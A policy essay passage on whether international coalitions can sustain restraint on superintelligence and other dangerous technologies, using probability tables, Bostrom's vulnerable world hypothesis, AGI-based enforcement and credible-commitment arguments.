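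Two political proposals from November 2026 leave the treatment of outsiders largely open. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI laboratories agree on evolving limits and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. Such an agreement would not bind a laboratory that declined to join. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's outline of the planned "Manchester Compact" covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but includes no penalties for countries that stay out.

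## Arguments about whether enforcement could last indefinitely

MIRI's treaty drafters think that restraint on superintelligence might have to last for decades. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a weakest-link good, that ten actors could violate the coalition's limits, but that each now has a 1 percent chance each year of committing a violation that the coalition fails to stop in time. These figures are invented, like the others in the table below. If the actors' chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. The coalition would have just over a 50 percent chance of failing within seven years and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting fifty.

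| Total yearly risk | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years | Never fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6% throughout | 37% | 0.7% | Under 0.01% | 0% |
| 1% throughout | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0% |
| 0.1% throughout | 99% | 95% | 90% | 0% |
| 9.6% at first, halving every decade | 37% | 15% | 14% | 14% |
| 1% at first, halving every decade | 90% | 82% | 82% | 82% |

A 90 percent chance of lasting a century requires a total yearly risk of failure of about 0.1 percent, or 0.01 percent for each of the ten actors. If each actor had a 10 percent chance of attempting a violation in a given year, the coalition would have to stop 99.9 percent of the attempts.

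If the yearly risk of failure stays constant, enforcement will eventually fail, however small that risk is. Enforcement could last forever only if the risk keeps falling fast enough that the sum of all future yearly risks is finite. Halving every decade is fast enough. If the risk instead fell to half its initial level in the second decade, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth and so on, the coalition would be certain to fail eventually. Starting from a risk of 1 percent a year, however, it would still have about a 60 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years.

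The spread of AI makes the decline in total risk harder to achieve. If the number of capable actors doubles every decade, each actor's risk has to fall to a quarter of its previous level each decade for the total to halve.

### Whether the risks are independent

Real actors respond to the same discoveries and the same penalties, so their risks are linked. If the ten actors would only ever violate the limits in the same years, the total yearly risk would be only 1 percent, and restraint would have a 61 percent chance of lasting fifty years.

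Uncertainty about how dangerous the situation is has a similar effect. Suppose all ten actors have the same yearly risk, which is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent. The average is still 1 percent, but the chance of lasting fifty years rises from under 1 percent to about 30 percent, nearly all of it from the safer case. A decade without a failure should then raise the probability of the safer case from 50 to 86 percent.

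Links between actors can also make enforcement harder. If someone publishes a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model, several outsiders may try it at once, and a coalition that can reliably stop one project may not be able to stop five. The first row of the table is therefore too crude to be a forecast and could be wrong in either direction.

### Violations by well-meaning actors

The more actors there are, the greater the risk that one of them breaks the restraint, even if none means any harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead.

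In their model, each of N agents wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm, and each estimates the action's value with an independent random error. If the action is harmful, each agent has a probability p of wrongly judging it to be good, and the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. This is the same formula as for the ten violators. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16 percent. The chance that at least one agent acts is then about 50 percent with four agents and 82 percent with ten.

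Penalties can help here because they discourage agents who expect only a modest benefit. If agents act only when their estimate is at least +1, the risk falls to 9 percent with four agents and 21 percent with ten. So a penalty too weak to stop a power-seeking state might still stop a developer that sincerely but slightly overrates its safety precautions.

The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse doesn't affect every kind of agent. Bostrom and colleagues agree that perfectly rational agents could escape it without communicating. Each would consider what everyone else's decision not to act implies, and would become more cautious. But few people reason this way, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest sharing information, deferring to existing institutions or holding a majority vote.

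A vote won't bind an actor determined to go ahead whatever the result. The vote may also be skewed if only actors able to build the technology take part, since those that always thought building it was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability.

The enforcers face the same problem. MIRI's draft treaty lets any member attack a suspected project without prior approval. If each of ten members has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that an innocent state is building superintelligence, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will make that mistake. Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem, because one overcautious member can block a justified response. A majority vote avoids both problems if there is time to hold one.

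### Technologies that almost anyone could use

Enforcement gets much harder if the number of potential violators rises from ten to millions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that anybody could have made a nuclear bomb by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. No coalition could have withheld glass, metal and batteries from the whole world, and the secret would have come out eventually.

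The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first moves far enough away from its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

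- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are highly illegal.
- No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems when states' vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

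Deterrence fails against people who don't care what happens to them, and reducing their number helps surprisingly little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would cut this kind of risk by only 5 to 10 percent, rather than by roughly half. The reduction is so small because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. It might take one such person to devastate civilization, or a thousand, or a million. If each order of magnitude in that range is about equally likely, halving the number of willing people changes the outcome only in a narrow range of cases.

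Bostrom concludes that the world would need what he calls preventive policing, meaning surveillance good enough to catch almost anyone who starts preparing an attack. In one scenario, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. The world would also need global governance strong enough to make every state take part, since an attacker in a single state without adequate controls could kill billions.

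Holding host states responsible would then go much further than Resolution 1540. A restraint coalition would have to penalize even a state that had no interest in the technology and refused to monitor its citizens only because its constitution protected privacy.

The coalition might also have to start early, because its enforcement system would take years to build, while a blogger could turn a laboratory's published result into a recipe for mass destruction within days. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused until a threat appears.

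### Tyranny, mistakes and better defenses

A system that can stop any small group from building a weapon can also stop it from organizing an opposition. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and doesn't try to settle whether the protection would be worth it. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if the wrong people captured it, no outside competitor could show a better way to live. Technical safeguards might help, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve any access to surveillance recordings, but it is an open question whether they would work in practice.

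The risk of tyranny accumulates just as the risk of a violation does. If the enforcing institution has a 0.5 percent chance each year of becoming a lasting tyranny, the chance over a century is 39 percent, even if nobody ever builds the forbidden technology. Indefinite enforcement therefore requires both risks to keep falling, and some measures that lower one will raise the other.

Enforcers would also make mistakes on a large scale. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 800,000 in total. To stay within that limit, the system could wrongly identify at most one innocent person in 10,000.

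The enforcers might be wrong about the technology itself. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied the prevailing opinion. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that dissenters who succeeded may be easier to remember than those who failed. Still, a coalition that suppressed every dissenter for a century would probably suppress some who were right.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger is growing. In a reply to Bostrom, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that nobody has produced a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, hacking or anything similar. He also warns against designing policy around unlikely extremes. Tests of open-weight models show hacking skill spreading quickly, though they measure ability rather than damage. But past damage is a weak guide to an invention that doesn't exist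 yet. Hanson's objection seems to count more against building universal surveillance now than against controlling a specific technology already shown to be dangerous.

Narrower controls carry less risk of tyranny. For example, governments could let a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting every laboratory buy its own DNA synthesizer. They would then have fewer people to watch, at least while synthesizers remain hard to build.

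Enforcement also doesn't have to last forever if adequate defenses are developed. In Bostrom's account, a period of vulnerability ends once people can prevent unacceptable damage at a reasonable cost. If that takes twenty years, a coalition with a constant 1 percent yearly risk of failure has an 82 percent chance of lasting long enough. A coalition whose yearly risk starts at 1 percent and halves every decade has the same chance of lasting forever. Where an adequate defense is possible, building it during the delay could therefore help as much as improving enforcement indefinitely.

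### Whether AI could make enforcement durable

Past coalitions depended on people who died, changed their minds or lost elections. Advanced AI might remove some of these causes of decay. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, summarizes a 2022 argument by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work that people can.

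In the simplest version, one dominant power wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to enforce that constitution and puts the AGI in charge of the police and the military, or designs all military and police AI to obey it. The power stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no accident can destroy them all. As later systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check whether they still have the same goals.

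Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way. Each would have to verify that all of the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty, which would require a much better understanding of what goes on inside AI models.

Forethought adds that an arrangement need not be permanent from the start. A government secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and then for another forty. This resembles the requirement that risk keep falling, but longer terms alone aren't enough. If each term carries a 10 percent chance of failure, a government that doubles its term each time has about a 48 percent chance of surviving seven terms, or 1,270 years. That is very durable by historical standards, but the chance of survival still falls toward zero as more terms pass. To last indefinitely, the government would also have to keep reducing the chance of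 failure per term.

Much of the argument assumes that power is concentrated. Forethought expects rapid AI progress would probably leave one country or alliance far stronger than all others, because a small lead could grow into a decisive one. A restraint coalition facing many independent holders of advanced AI is in nearly the opposite position. Each holder could make its own regime permanent, including a regime committed to developing what the coalition forbids. With ten holders, all ten would have to prove that they had no hidden military AI outside the treaty, and one successful cheat could be enough to defeat the treaty.

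Forethought describes a stable world with many powers. If defending territory becomes much easier than attacking it, even weak states can keep what they have, and the balance of power could last indefinitely. But the same advantage would protect an outsider's laboratories from the coalition. The coalition could no longer use force as a penalty, so it would have to depend on trade, control of inputs and persuasion.

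A coalition that restrains AI itself may have banned the systems that would make its enforcement last. It could use them only if it found a way to build them safely, and then much of the reason for the ban might disappear. The argument applies better to a coalition that permits advanced AI and uses it to restrain something else, such as engineered pathogens.

Enforcement might also become stable once people have discovered nearly everything they can about technology. No new method would then suddenly make violations easier, and a coalition's risk of failure could settle close to zero. But a coalition that bans AI research also delays that point.

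### Whether violators would outgrow the coalition

Even a coalition that detects every violation can lose its power to punish. If ignoring the limits makes a state richer or stronger, states that ignore them will control a growing share of the world's resources. The coalition's share would shrink, and its penalties would hurt less.

How soon this happens depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose violators start with 5 percent of the world economy and the coalition with the other 95 percent.

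| Extra yearly growth from violating | Time until violators match the coalition |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | About 2,900 years |
| 1 point | About 290 years |
| 5 points | About 59 years |
| 20 points | About 15 years |

The argument therefore fails in practice when the gains from violating are small, because over 2,900 years other changes would matter far more than a tenth of a percentage point of growth. It also has little bearing on technologies that produce no income, such as bombs and pathogens. It is most worrying for AI, which may increase growth directly and help its owner invent other things.

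Enforcement can also fail even when penalties keep pace with the violator's growth. A fixed fine doesn't keep pace, since one that costs the violator 5 percent of its income today will cost only 0.5 percent once its economy is ten times larger. Taking a constant share of output works better but may only delay the violator. If it permanently lost a fifth of its output but kept growing 5 percentage points a year faster than the coalition, it would catch up only about four and a half years later than otherwise. To prevent that, the penalty has to cancel the extra growth. Withholding chips might do so as long as the growth depends on chips the violator can't make. A tariff might not, especially as violators trade more with one another.

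The comparison with biology is also loose. A faster-breeding variety passes on its traits, but governments can abandon a policy or copy someone else's. With only a few dozen relevant states, one leader's decision could matter more than decades of slightly faster growth. Cooperation may also have economic benefits if coalition members trade more freely and spend less on arms. A coalition that is hard to conquer could survive being outgrown, though it might no longer be able to enforce anything beyond its borders.

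### Whether outsiders can trust the enforcers

Outsiders have to believe that the coalition will punish them if they violate its limits and leave them alone if they comply. In the worked example at the start, the expected penalty and the cost of development totaled 112, while the technology was worth 100 to the outsider. Suppose the outsider also sees a 5 percent chance that a powerful coalition will one day attack it even if it abstains, that the attack would do 300 in damage, and that having the technology would prevent the attack. The technology is then worth 115 to the outsider, so it goes ahead with development.

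*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained a decisive advantage over them. Without such reassurance, a rival might start a war to prevent the United States from gaining that advantage.

Promises may fail for two reasons. First, consequences that deter a state today may barely deter it once it is far richer and stronger, just as a fixed fine deters a violator less as the violator grows richer. Second, intentions change. Even if today's leaders are sincere, their successors may not be, and the prospect of overwhelming power may tempt even sincere leaders to break their word.

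A state can't make its promise of restraint credible by spending a lot of money to show good faith. Suppose domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive state. If it spends 30 to look peaceful, that money is gone whatever it does later, so it still gains 100 by attacking when it can. An aggressive state also has at least as much reason as a peaceful one to spend money to gain time, so rivals learn nothing from the spending. A penalty that applies only if a state breaks its promise works better, but it has to be at least as large as the gain from domination. A penalty of 30 would still leave the aggressor a gain of 70 from attacking. Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be large enough, particularly if the country no longer needs anyone's goodwill.

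Patell and Guest therefore consider more drastic mechanisms:

- A state could house many of its AI chips abroad, where the host could seize them if the state broke its promise, as in one of MIRI's stronger options.
- It could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or that stop working when they enter a rival's territory.
- Automatic switches could disable its military data centers if they detected that it had struck first.

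Each of these measures has weaknesses. A state with overwhelming power might take its chips back by force. Rivals would have to check that the state had no other weapons without such limits, and either side might try to fool the sensors. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept measures like these today.

Rivals are easier to reassure when they are unsure whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, or whether the United States would abuse one. It may then be enough to make an attack look less likely through weaker measures, such as regular diplomacy and a larger role for Congress in decisions to strike first.

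Outsiders have less to fear from a restraint coalition than from the state in this model, because the coalition's members give up superintelligence themselves. But outsiders would want proof of this, which could mean letting their inspectors track computing inside the most powerful member states. If members place chips in another country's custody, that country should be neutral, because an outsider might seize the chips for a forbidden project.

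Patell and Guest also point out that a rival may need reassurance only until it catches up or the balance of power shifts in some other way. Outsiders to a permanent restraint coalition can't count on catching up, because the coalition exists to prevent it. They would have to trust its present leaders and every government that later inherits its powers.
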